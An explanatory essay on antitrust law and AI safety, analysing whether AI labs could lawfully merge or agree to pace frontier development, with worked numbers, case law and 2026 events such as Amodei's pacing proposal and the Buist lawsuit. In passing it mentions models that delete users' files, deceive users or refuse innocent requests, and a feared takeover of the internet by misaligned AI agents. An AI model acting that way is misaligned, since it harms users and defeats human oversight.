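The draft also covers collective benefits, which reach a wider section of society. The harmed consumers' own share of these benefits must fully compensate them, a test much like the one in the Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements.

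Companies have had little success with such arguments so far. The economic consultancy Analysis Group (2026) noted in November 2026 that the European Commission had never cleared a merger solely because of its benefits. This is partly because officials approve most mergers before they need to weigh benefits against harm. But the new guidelines don't remove the basic concern about market power. The Brussels Times' *EU eases merger rules to enhance businesses' ability to compete* (2026) reports that the Commission will keep blocking deals that give a few companies too much power at consumers' expense.

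### Three ways to describe the benefit

Laboratories A and B could argue that ending their race would make AI safer. The benefit they claim might be the delay itself, a safer model that the delay makes possible, or better safety research that happens to come with a delay.

| Condition | The delay itself | A safer model | Pooled safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the merger | Doubtful, since A could wait alone | Doubtful, since A could test for longer alone | Sometimes, if the research needs close integration |
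| Verifiable | The delay is, but the harm avoided is hard to measure | Partly, through tests | Partly, through trials of each company's tools |
| Good for customers | Only if they gain more than they lose by waiting | Yes, if they value the extra safety enough | Yes, if it improves the models they use |
| Not a product of weaker competition | No | Doubtful, since weaker competition provides the extra time | Yes, if the research doesn't depend on the delay |

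### The delay itself

If A and B claimed the delay as the benefit, American officials would reject the claim because the delay is a reduction in output that would result from A no longer competing with B. The delay would be evidence of both the harm and the supposed benefit.

A lawyer could reply that the 2010 definition excludes only *anticompetitive* reductions, and that holding back a dangerous product isn't anticompetitive. That reading is reasonable, but officials decide what is anticompetitive mainly by looking at customers in the affected market, and A's customers want the model. The argument is stronger if the model would injure those customers, for example by deleting their files, but then A would have a commercial reason to fix the model without merging.

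The 2023 wording leads to a similar dispute. The lawyer could say that subscribers who keep the old model at the old price have seen no "worsening of terms." Officials would compare that with the better model subscribers would have had without the merger.

In the EU, A and B could present the delay as a collective benefit. Imagine that it costs each of 45 million subscribers €10, and prevents cyberattacks that would cost every one of the EU's roughly 450 million residents €5:

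- Cost to subscribers: 45 million × €10 = €450 million
- Damage prevented: 450 million × €5 = €2.25 billion

The delay prevents damage worth five times what it costs, but it still fails the draft's test because each subscriber loses €10 and gains only €5.

Subscribers' concern for other people might make up the difference. Wolters Kluwer argues that consumers may value benefits to others, to future generations or to society, so a subscriber who would pay €5 to protect everyone else would break even. A and B could try to measure this with a survey, but people often overstate what they would pay for a good cause. Even an average of €5 wouldn't be enough, because the draft requires full compensation for "substantially all harmed consumers", including those who care only about getting the new model.

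### A safer model

Officials are more likely to listen if A and B argue that a year of extra testing would give subscribers a better product. American and European officials count better quality as a possible benefit. The Commission can also compare effects in different years under the draft by discounting them.

If waiting costs a subscriber €60 in the first year, and the safer model is then worth an extra €25 a year for three years, the gain at a discount rate of 5 percent is:

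25/1.05 + 25/1.05² + 25/1.05³ ≈ €68

The subscriber has a net gain of €8. If the testing has a 75 percent chance of making the model safer, the expected gain before losses falls to €51, and the subscriber is worse off overall. The three years of benefits would roughly fit the period in which the European Commission has accepted benefits in the past. Wolters Kluwer puts that period at three to four years after a merger closes.

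The result also depends on what kind of safety the testing provides. Subscribers gain directly from a model that makes fewer serious mistakes, but they gain little from one that refuses to help criminals, and may like it less if it also refuses innocent requests.

A and B would find it harder to show that the extra testing required a merger, since A could test for another year by itself. A would answer that its customers would leave for B in the meantime. They might, but perhaps partly because they can't tell which model is safer, and an independent safety certificate could help them tell. In 2010, American officials said they would consider only alternatives that were practical for the companies, so A and B could still succeed if no certificate existed and nobody was likely to create one.

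Under the 2010 guidelines, if a benefit would eventually have arrived without the merger, officials would count only the time gained. If researchers needed three years to develop protection whether or not A and B merged, a merger that only postponed the model wouldn't bring the protection any sooner. A and B could claim a timing advantage only if they finished the safety work earlier together than apart.

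If another laboratory, C, is close behind, the merged company has almost as much reason to hurry as A and B had before. If no such laboratory exists, the merger may end the race, but it also creates a monopoly, and the 2010 guidelines said that efficiencies "almost never justify a merger to monopoly or near-monopoly". Officials would therefore be least willing to approve the merger when A and B had the best evidence that it would improve safety.

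### Pooled safety research

A and B could instead argue that each has safety tools the other lacks. Suppose each has a monitoring program that catches 60 percent of a model's harmful actions. If the two programs miss actions independently, using both would catch:

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84 percent

In practice the two programs would probably miss many of the same actions, so the gain would be smaller. But A and B could test them together before the merger and show officials the results. That would be better evidence than a prediction that people will be more careful once they stop racing.

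This benefit doesn't come from weaker competition, since the programs would work equally well together if both companies released their models on schedule. It could also qualify under the EU draft as a dynamic efficiency, a category that includes technology transfer and better use of scarce research resources.

Officials would ask why A and B couldn't license their tools to each other or set up a joint research project. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models while remaining rivals. But under the draft, such alternatives may be unrealistic if the work requires substantial integration, confidential know-how, or investments that expose one partner to exploitation by the other. Some safety research fits this description. A researcher who wants to know why a model deceives its users may need to study its internal workings, and a rival with that access could copy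 them.

Pooled research can therefore still count as a benefit, but the delay would count as a harm. Officials would ask whether the merged company could use the better monitoring and still launch A's model on time. If it could, they would have no reason to accept the delay for the sake of the research.

A and B might strengthen their case with a binding promise. The UK approved the merger of the mobile networks Vodafone and Three in 2024 after the companies committed to upgrade their combined network over eight years. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, cites the case to show that investment commitments can be "real, verifiable, and sufficient to offset harm". A and B could similarly promise to keep a certain number of researchers working on safety and to publish their tools. Such a promise would make the benefit easier to verify, but officials could still ask why the companies needed to merge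 before making it.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI once promised something close to what A and B propose. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race that left too little time for safety. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

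The promise hasn't clearly lapsed, but OpenAI no longer emphasizes it. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the company's new statement of principles by its chief executive, leaves it out, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, two months after Altman's statement. Altman doesn't say that the company has withdrawn the promise, though he says it will be transparent about changes to its principles. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

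Merger officials could review what OpenAI did under the promise only if it involved an acquisition. There would be no merger if OpenAI just stopped its own work, but there might be one if it sold its data centres to the other project or transferred its researchers and technology. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and made related licensing arrangements. The CMA decided that year that this amounted to a merger, but cleared it.

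Both sides could then use the charter as evidence. Under the EU draft, officials give more weight to documents that companies wrote before they had a deal to defend, and OpenAI wrote its promise years in advance. But the charter also states plainly that the purpose is to stop competing. The project that triggered the promise would probably be the leader, so the deal would join the leader to one of its strongest rivals. And if that project had a 55 percent chance of success within two years, customers would face a 45 percent chance of losing a competitor without getting AGI in that time.

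OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the deal removed no competition because the company would have stopped competing anyway. American officials accept a similar argument about failing companies, because customers lose nothing if the company's assets would have left the market regardless. But the company normally has to show that it can't pay its debts, can't reorganize in bankruptcy, and has tried to find a buyer that would do less harm to competition. A healthy company that leaves on principle doesn't meet these conditions. OpenAI would also have trouble proving that it was certain to leave, since it decides whether another project is safe enough to assist.

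### The case for counting the delay

The best argument for counting a delay doesn't depend on benefits to outsiders. An AI catastrophe could kill subscribers along with everyone else, so even a test that looks only at customers should take it into account. If a year's delay costs a subscriber $200, and the subscriber's life is worth $10 million by the usual American estimate, the delay pays for itself if it lowers the subscriber's chance of being killed by:

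$200 / $10 million = 1 in 50,000

Many people who study AI risk would expect a year of careful work to reduce the risk by more than that. If they are right, refusing to count the reduction as a benefit would leave customers worse off by the law's own standard.

European law gives this argument some support. Under Article 2 of the EU Merger Regulation, the Commission must consider technical and economic progress "provided that it is to the consumers' advantage". A lawyer could argue that a model likely to injure consumers isn't progress of that kind.

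The European Commission also accepts uncertainty about harm, since it can object to a merger before anyone knows what products would be lost. Wolters Kluwer's article on efficiencies contrasts this with the treatment of benefits, where companies have to show that their innovation is likely to succeed. If officials can count the loss of inventions that don't exist yet, A and B could fairly ask them to count the prevention of a possible disaster as a benefit.

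However, nobody can currently verify a change of 1 in 50,000 in the risk of an AI catastrophe, so A and B and their critics could each choose a figure that supported their own position. The merger might even increase the risk, because the merged company could use both companies' chips and researchers to build later models sooner.

### A permanent merger for a temporary delay

The strongest objection is that a merger lasts much longer than the delay it is supposed to provide. American officials said in 2010 that most mergers between competitors end competition between them "completely and permanently". A and B might need only a year to test the new model, but their customers would permanently lose the benefits of competition between them.

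Suppose the year's delay brings a one-time benefit worth 50, and the loss of competition costs customers a fixed amount every year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a permanent loss of 2.5 a year has a present value of 50 (2.5 / 0.05). If customers lose more than 2.5 a year, the merger does more harm than good, even though the delay itself was worthwhile.

The merger also would not require the merged company to delay a dangerous model. If the model took no sales from B, it would still be profitable, so the company would have no commercial reason to delay it. But the company might drop a safer replacement for B's model to protect its existing sales.

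Officials could deal with this by approving the merger only if the company promised to withhold dangerous models until an outside tester had cleared them. They would then need to decide which models were dangerous and check the tests for years. The two laboratories would also still be one company after the promise expired. If A and B instead stayed separate and agreed to wait a year, they could compete again afterward.

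## Could rival AI laboratories lawfully agree to slow down?

In the United States, rival laboratories probably could not lawfully agree to hold back better models. A judge could condemn the agreement as a limit on output without hearing any evidence about safety. Even a judge who heard that evidence would have trouble accepting it as a defence, because the Supreme Court has refused to let an industry argue that competition makes its work too dangerous. Laboratories have more freedom to test models together and share warnings, as long as each decides for itself when to release. European law would let laboratories argue that a slowdown does more good than harm, but they would have to prove it.

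### The engineers' safety defence

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred competitive bidding by forbidding engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The client could reject the fee and start again with another engineer, but could never compare two prices side by side.

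The society argued that the ban protected the public, because engineers who competed on price would cut corners and might design dangerous structures. The argument had some merit, since many of the victims of a bridge collapse had no part in hiring the engineer, just as patients have no part in buying the AI model that criminals use to attack their hospital.

The trial judge rejected the defence without deciding whether competitive bidding made structures less safe, and the Supreme Court held that the judge didn't need to decide. The Court explained that under the rule of reason, a court asks how a restraint affects competition, not whether competition is good for the public, because Congress has already decided that it is. The Court called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

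The justices also thought an exception for dangerous products would have no limit. Badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people, so their makers could all claim it. And the Court expected competition to improve safety, because a buyer who can compare offers can choose the safer one. This argument is weaker when the danger falls on people other than the buyer.

The decision left some room for safety rules. The Court said that a profession's ethical norms may promote competition, and that judges should assess them under the rule of reason. A rule against deceptive bids, for example, would help clients choose. In a footnote, the Court added that lower courts had upheld safety restrictions on how companies sold a product, if these didn't harm competition and served the seller's main purpose of protecting the public. In one such case, a maker of hair products barred its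 dealers from selling salon-strength products to untrained customers. But that company was restricting sales of its own products, whereas a slowdown would be an agreement among rivals.

Justice Harry Blackmun, in a separate opinion, thought the majority had gone too far and suggested that some ethical rules might be worth keeping even if they noticeably reduced competition. A court that wanted to treat AI differently could build on that view, but only one other justice joined him.

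### Limits on output

The second important precedent is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the universities of Oklahoma and Georgia challenged the NCAA's limit on how many football games each school could televise. The Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily apply the per se rule to condemn agreements among competitors to limit output, because such agreements are so likely to harm competition.

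The Court then made an exception and applied the rule of reason, because college football can't exist unless rival teams agree on some things, such as the rules of the game. The NCAA still lost. It had defended its limits on televised games by arguing that broadcasts would draw fans away from stadiums, and the Court replied that schools couldn't protect ticket sales by giving viewers fewer games.

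Felstead points out that rivals who pause together are agreeing not to develop or release products, so a coordinated pause looks like a limit on output. The laboratories could not easily use the football exception, because they already build models without an agreement. They would have to argue that *safe* models can't exist without one, and if rivals had released models safely on their own, that would be evidence against them.

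The laboratories could also argue that judges have little experience with agreements to delay dangerous research. In Alston, the college athletes' case, the Supreme Court reserved the per se rule for familiar kinds of restraint. A pause that begins when a model fails a safety test and ends when the developer fixes the problem doesn't look much like an ordinary cartel. This is a reasonable argument for a full hearing, but it may fail. In a 1982 case about doctors' fees, the Court applied the per se rule to price fixing even though courts had little experience with antitrust in medicine. A judge could likewise treat a pause as a familiar limit on output, despite having little experience with the AI industry.

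### From a voluntary pause to a binding pact

*Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work. Other developers, once told of the failure, would pause work on similar models until someone had investigated the danger and the models met agreed safety thresholds.

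The legal risk depends on what commits a laboratory to pause. Felstead compares several versions:

| Version | What makes a laboratory pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, since the laboratories haven't agreed on anything |
| Shared auditor | A contract between each laboratory and the same auditor | Moderate, since the separate contracts may work like a pact |
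| Binding pact | A contract among the laboratories | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Legal duty | A statute | Very low, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

A voluntary pause carries the least legal risk, but it gives each laboratory a reason to let the others wait while it continues. Suppose two laboratories each gain 30 if both wait and 20 if both race, counting everything each cares about, including safety. If only one waits, it gets 5 and the other gets 40. Each does better by racing whatever the other does (40 instead of 30, or 20 instead of 5), so both race and get 20. Felstead gives a real example from 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused.

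Those numbers could also apply to two companies deciding whether to cut prices. Both would earn more if both kept prices high, but each gains by undercutting the other. Antitrust law deliberately keeps companies in that position because their customers benefit. Advocates of a pause want to free the laboratories from it because they think the public is losing. The law has no simple way to let the laboratories agree to slow down without also giving them a way to avoid competing on price.

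In the shared-auditor version, a laboratory may have to stop because of someone else's failed test. Suppose four laboratories are building similar models, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing a test in a given quarter. If a failure stops only the laboratory concerned, each has a 10 percent chance of pausing. If any failure stops all four, the chance is:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 percent

The extra 24 percentage points come from the laboratories' commitments to one another, which are what worry Felstead. When rivals' separate contracts with one partner together bind the group, courts call the arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. In 2015 the Second Circuit found that Apple had organized one among e-book publishers to fix prices.

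A legally safer design would have the auditor stop only the laboratory that failed and warn the others. They would learn of the danger just as quickly, but each would decide alone how to respond. This gives up some protection, since one of the four might carry on.

Felstead thinks the conflict is hard to avoid. A pause works better if the laboratories commit to it, notify each other, check compliance and punish anyone who cheats. But a plaintiff could use each of these features to prove that an agreement exists.

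The loss to customers could be large. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete by itself doubles roughly every four months. If a pause stopped that progress for a year, customers would miss three doublings, and their models would handle tasks only an eighth as long as they otherwise could. Safety researchers want more time partly because progress is this fast.

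### The proposals of 2026

In an essay that Felstead discussed in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It did not think a unilateral pause would achieve much, because another company would take the lead. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

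The letter carries little antitrust risk, because rivals can lawfully lobby together. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that railroads could campaign jointly for laws that would hurt trucking companies. That protection doesn't cover an agreement among rivals to follow a rule the government hasn't made.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

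1. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this by itself.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step is the most likely to violate section 1. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But a waiver only for conversations might not cover a resulting agreement on pace.

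Amodei also wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was explaining why companies might accept a slowdown, but a plaintiff could quote him to show that each company would no longer worry about losing customers to a faster rival.

The other companies' leaders replied the same day. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Altman wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI posted "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, according to the Associated Press.

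Altman later added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He may have meant only work that needs no exemption, such as admitting evaluators. He could also have meant, more broadly, that OpenAI was ready to coordinate on pace without legal protection.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California, seeking to represent paid subscribers nationwide. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as users in Florida and California. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they accuse the companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They want a jury trial,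 an injunction and triple damages. News outlets had reported no ruling on the complaint by early December 2026.

The plaintiffs argue that a subscription is worth less if the companies have agreed to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce". Subscribers pay partly for improvements that arrive during their subscription, so the argument applies the presumption that faster innovation benefits consumers.

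Imagine that competition would normally add $1 to the monthly value of a subscription each month, and that an agreement halves this. After T months, the subscriber is getting $0.50 × T less value each month than competition would have provided. The total loss so far is:

0.5 × T²/2 = T²/4 dollars

After a year, the loss is $36 per subscriber. For ten million subscribers that would be $360 million, or $1.08 billion after tripling. Under US antitrust law, each member of a conspiracy can be liable for the whole amount, so a laboratory might have to compensate its rivals' customers as well as its own.

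But after six days, or 0.2 months, the loss is one cent. The plaintiffs would therefore have a better claim for damages if the agreement began earlier. Eastman (2026), in *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*, reports that they allege the coordination took shape months before September, but the Associated Press describes them as arguing that it largely took place on 12 September. The injunction may matter more than the damages, because to win it the plaintiffs need only show that an agreement threatens to harm them.

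Their evidence is almost entirely public. Stan reports that the complaint cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' posts as acceptance, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The confirmation came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for several weeks.

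The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and that carrying on without a waiver shows that they intended to coordinate anyway. The first argument is weak, because a company that asks whether something is lawful may simply want to obey the law. If judges treated such requests as evidence of guilt, companies would have a reason to stop asking. The second argument depends on what the companies did after Amodei asked.

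The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among profit-seeking companies control its safety. So the plaintiffs and the companies may agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about who should decide how fast it develops. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

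### How the companies could defend themselves

The companies could argue that they made no agreement, because four executives expressed similar opinions and each company remained free to do as it liked. Altman's "I agree" may mean only that he shared Amodei's view. None of the public statements quoted above sets a rate of progress, a date or a penalty. The evidence also differs between defendants. Lehane's remark didn't mention SpaceXAI, whose best-known statement on the subject is Musk's three-word post.

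In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed a complaint against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories. One chief executive had said publicly that entering a rival's territory might make quick money but wouldn't be right. The Court thought the companies' behaviour was as consistent with separate decisions as with an agreement, so the plaintiffs needed more facts suggesting an agreement.

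However, companies can form an agreement without signing a contract. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients, and demanded new restrictions on how other cinemas showed their films. The distributors went along with much of it. The Supreme Court held that a jury or judge could infer a conspiracy, because each distributor knew the plan needed the others to take part and joined it. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did too. If the companies then slowed down together, that statement could support a similar inference.

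The FTC could act even if nobody had accepted Amodei's proposal. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to tell the company's only major rival how both could raise prices. The FTC treated this as an illegal invitation to collude. Amodei's essay is different because it also addressed governments and gave a public reason for the proposal. Private plaintiffs such as the subscribers can't sue under the law the FTC relied on.

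The companies could argue that subscribers have lost nothing. The essay hasn't changed prices, and Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training and that progress would "still seem fast". To calculate damages, the plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would have been without an agreement, and separate the agreement's effect from that of each company's own caution. For example, if Anthropic would have spent an extra month on testing anyway, the agreement didn't cause that delay.

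Subscribers also want different things, which makes it harder to treat them as one class with the same injury. One may want the most capable model as soon as possible, while another would rather wait for a model that doesn't delete files. This defence would be much weaker against a fixed one-year delay, because the plaintiffs could point to particular products that customers did not receive.

Another case shows that AI users may struggle to bring antitrust claims. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, alleging that it harmed OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, a federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration. The Buist plaintiffs have a stronger position in one respect, because they allege an agreement among the companies that sell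 to them.

**A procompetitive benefit.** If a judge applied the rule of reason, the companies could argue that a slower pace would let the market produce more over time. Suppose models are worth 110 a year to customers if the companies race, but there is a 30 percent chance that an accident at the end of the first year shuts the industry for the next four. If the companies slow down, the first year is worth only 90, but the chance of an accident falls to 5 percent and later years are still worth 110. Over five years, customers can expect:

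- Racing: 110 + 0.70 × 440 = 418
- Slowing down: 90 + 0.95 × 440 = 508

This is a better argument than the engineers had, because it rests on benefits to AI customers rather than to other people. The companies could also explain that they needed to act together because an accident at one laboratory might lead the government to close all of them. But the argument depends on the two probabilities, which nobody can measure well. A judge who followed Professional Engineers closely might still treat it as a claim that competition is dangerous and refuse to consider the figures.

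A common safety test would be easier to defend. Customers can't easily tell which model is safest, and a test whose results every company reported in the same way would help them compare. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that private safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and companies can't bias the process to suppress rival products. Such a test would increase competition on safety, as long as the companies didn't also agree on when to release the models that passed.

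Courts allow some restraints, known as ancillary restraints, when they are needed to support a legitimate joint project. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists projects that laboratories might share, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents and near misses, pooling computing power for safety work, and building models for use in safety tests.

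Some of these projects need a restraint to work. If laboratory A lets B's researchers examine an unreleased model for six weeks, A may want B to promise not to copy what it learns. B may want A to hold the model until the tests are over, so that its researchers' work isn't wasted. Both promises are limited to the model and the test. An agreement to hold back every new model for a year, with some joint testing in the meantime, is different because the testing could go ahead without the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, which is evidence that cooperation on safety doesn't always require a slowdown.

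This is probably the companies' safest defence, but it would protect only a small part of what Amodei proposed. It could cover a few weeks' wait for a joint test, but not a limit on how fast the whole industry improves.

Felstead thinks a court might treat a monitored pause, triggered by failed evaluations, more leniently than other limits on output, because the dangers of AI could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't party to any sale. But even a company that eventually won could spend years defending itself against subscribers and state attorneys general, who don't have to follow the federal government's decisions about when to sue.

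### The government's reaction

The Trump administration has shown little interest in granting an exemption. On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was concerned that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies stop competing with one another. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026).

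This is a serious concern because a cartel would want both of those things, but companies that sincerely wanted a slowdown might also ask for them. If only the leaders slowed down, less careful developers could catch up, so the leaders would want rules that covered everyone. The requests alone therefore don't reveal the companies' motives. Their willingness to accept burdensome rules, such as outside inspections or a limit on their own largest training runs, would be better evidence.

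Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. This request goes much further than Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations. Outside the administration, Hanley and Rao (2026) are also sceptical. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they also suggest how companies could structure safety talks.

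President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to the Associated Press. On 29 September he hosted the major AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, which consists of voluntary commitments to safety practices. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

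The accord gives the companies some help in defending their safety work politically, but it probably wouldn't legally protect an agreement to slow down. In the 1940 case *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil*, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their efforts to support prices. The Supreme Court replied that only Congress could grant immunity. Similarly, the government sued American carmakers over joint work on exhaust fumes that it had earlier encouraged.

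By November, Amodei was concentrating on legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined principles for a law on frontier AI and described the steps Anthropic was already taking as "voluntary and unilateral". This approach is safer under section 1, because a company doesn't conspire with anyone by limiting itself or by asking Congress to limit everyone. But until a law passes, Anthropic alone bears the disadvantage of any delay.

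### A lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November, Public Citizen, a consumer organization, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

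The companies in Buist therefore face two nearly opposite complaints. The subscribers say the companies agreed to improve their models too slowly, while the nonprofits say the companies shouldn't be improving the most advanced models at all. Public warnings by the companies' leaders help both sets of plaintiffs, since the subscribers see them as evidence of an agreement and the nonprofits see them as evidence of danger.

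The two suits don't necessarily conflict in law. If the nonprofits won, each company would have to obey the court's order, and companies don't form a conspiracy by separately obeying a court. A settlement would be riskier, because if the five companies ended the case by promising one another to stop, they would be making the kind of agreement the subscribers complain about. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) that the terms on which rivals settle a lawsuit can violate antitrust law.

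The nonprofits' approach has one clear advantage over a private pact, since a judge would hear evidence about the danger from both sides before ordering anyone to stop. But a state court judge is an awkward choice to set the pace of a worldwide industry, and an order against five American companies wouldn't bind their foreign rivals.

### Article 101(3)

The European Commission would probably call a joint delay a restriction by object, as it did when German carmakers agreed to limit how well they cleaned diesel exhaust. The laboratories could still try to justify their agreement under Article 101(3), whereas in the United States they could not justify an agreement found illegal under the per se rule.

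The laboratories would have to prove that their agreement meets all four conditions for an exemption under Article 101(3) of the EU's competition rules. They couldn't avoid this by arguing that safety is a legitimate aim. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed arguments from legitimate aims for some professional and sporting rules, but it held in December 2023 that they can't justify restrictions by object.

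Unlike the makers of washing machines, the companies also couldn't apply for a formal exemption. Constantin writes that Europe "has no waiver to grant" because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only safe harbour for standards agreed among competitors covers sustainability. However, the Commission can still declare on its own initiative that Article 101 doesn't apply to an agreement. Without such a declaration, companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreement meets the conditions for exemption, and they risk a fine of up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover if they are wrong.

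An agreement to pause after a failed safety test could plausibly meet the first condition, technical or economic progress, if the pause led to a safer model. A fixed delay with no plan for using the time would have a much weaker claim.

The second condition is that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit. If a pause protects everyone equally, the number of people it protects who don't subscribe doesn't affect the result. For example, a pause that costs each subscriber €10 and gives every resident €12 of protection would pass whether one resident in ten subscribes or nine in ten. The companies would therefore have to focus on dangers that subscribers themselves face, such as a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

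The third condition allows only restrictions that are necessary to achieve the benefit. The companies would have to explain why each could not pause on its own. Like the makers of washing machines, they could argue that customers would leave any company that acted alone. They would also have to explain why existing law isn't enough. As Felstead notes, the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the dangers. A pause that covered one dangerous capability, and ended once a developer had fixed the problem, would be easier to defend than a pause on all new models.

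The fourth condition, that substantial competition remain, is hard to meet because a slowdown works best when every serious developer joins. Customers can switch to any developer that stays out, and the danger may then arrive as soon as it would have without the agreement. But if every developer joins, they stop competing on how capable their models are, which matters most to many customers. The washing-machine agreement covered nearly the whole market and still passed, because the companies could compete on price and on efficiency above the minimum. Laboratories could preserve more competition by agreeing on the safety tests a model must pass and leaving each company free to pass them as quickly as it can.

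## How could the law tell a dangerous technology from an unwelcome rival?

Lawmakers could require evidence that is easier for a company with a real safety concern to provide than for a cartel, such as a failed test that an outsider has checked. American officials could set such requirements in guidance, or Congress could put them in an antitrust exemption or in a law that orders a delay. A bill introduced in the Senate in July 2026 would exempt joint delays in AI, but it lacks most of these requirements.

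A safety rule can protect the public and also shield large companies from competition. Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, reports that critics warn the push for AI safety is designed to sideline American companies that favour open-source models, which anyone can download. Suppose leading laboratories agreed that developers must be able to withdraw any model that proves dangerous. Companies that publish their models couldn't comply, because they can't take back copies that others have downloaded. The rule would address a real danger, but it would also remove some of the leading laboratories' cheapest competitors.

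### Guidance from officials

On 23 February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments on possible new guidelines for collaboration among competitors. They had withdrawn the 2000 guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Under the old guidelines, officials would normally leave a collaboration alone if the participants together had no more than 20 percent of the market. They would also normally leave joint research alone if at least three other independent research efforts could take its place. Felstead thinks these provisions would probably not help frontier laboratories.

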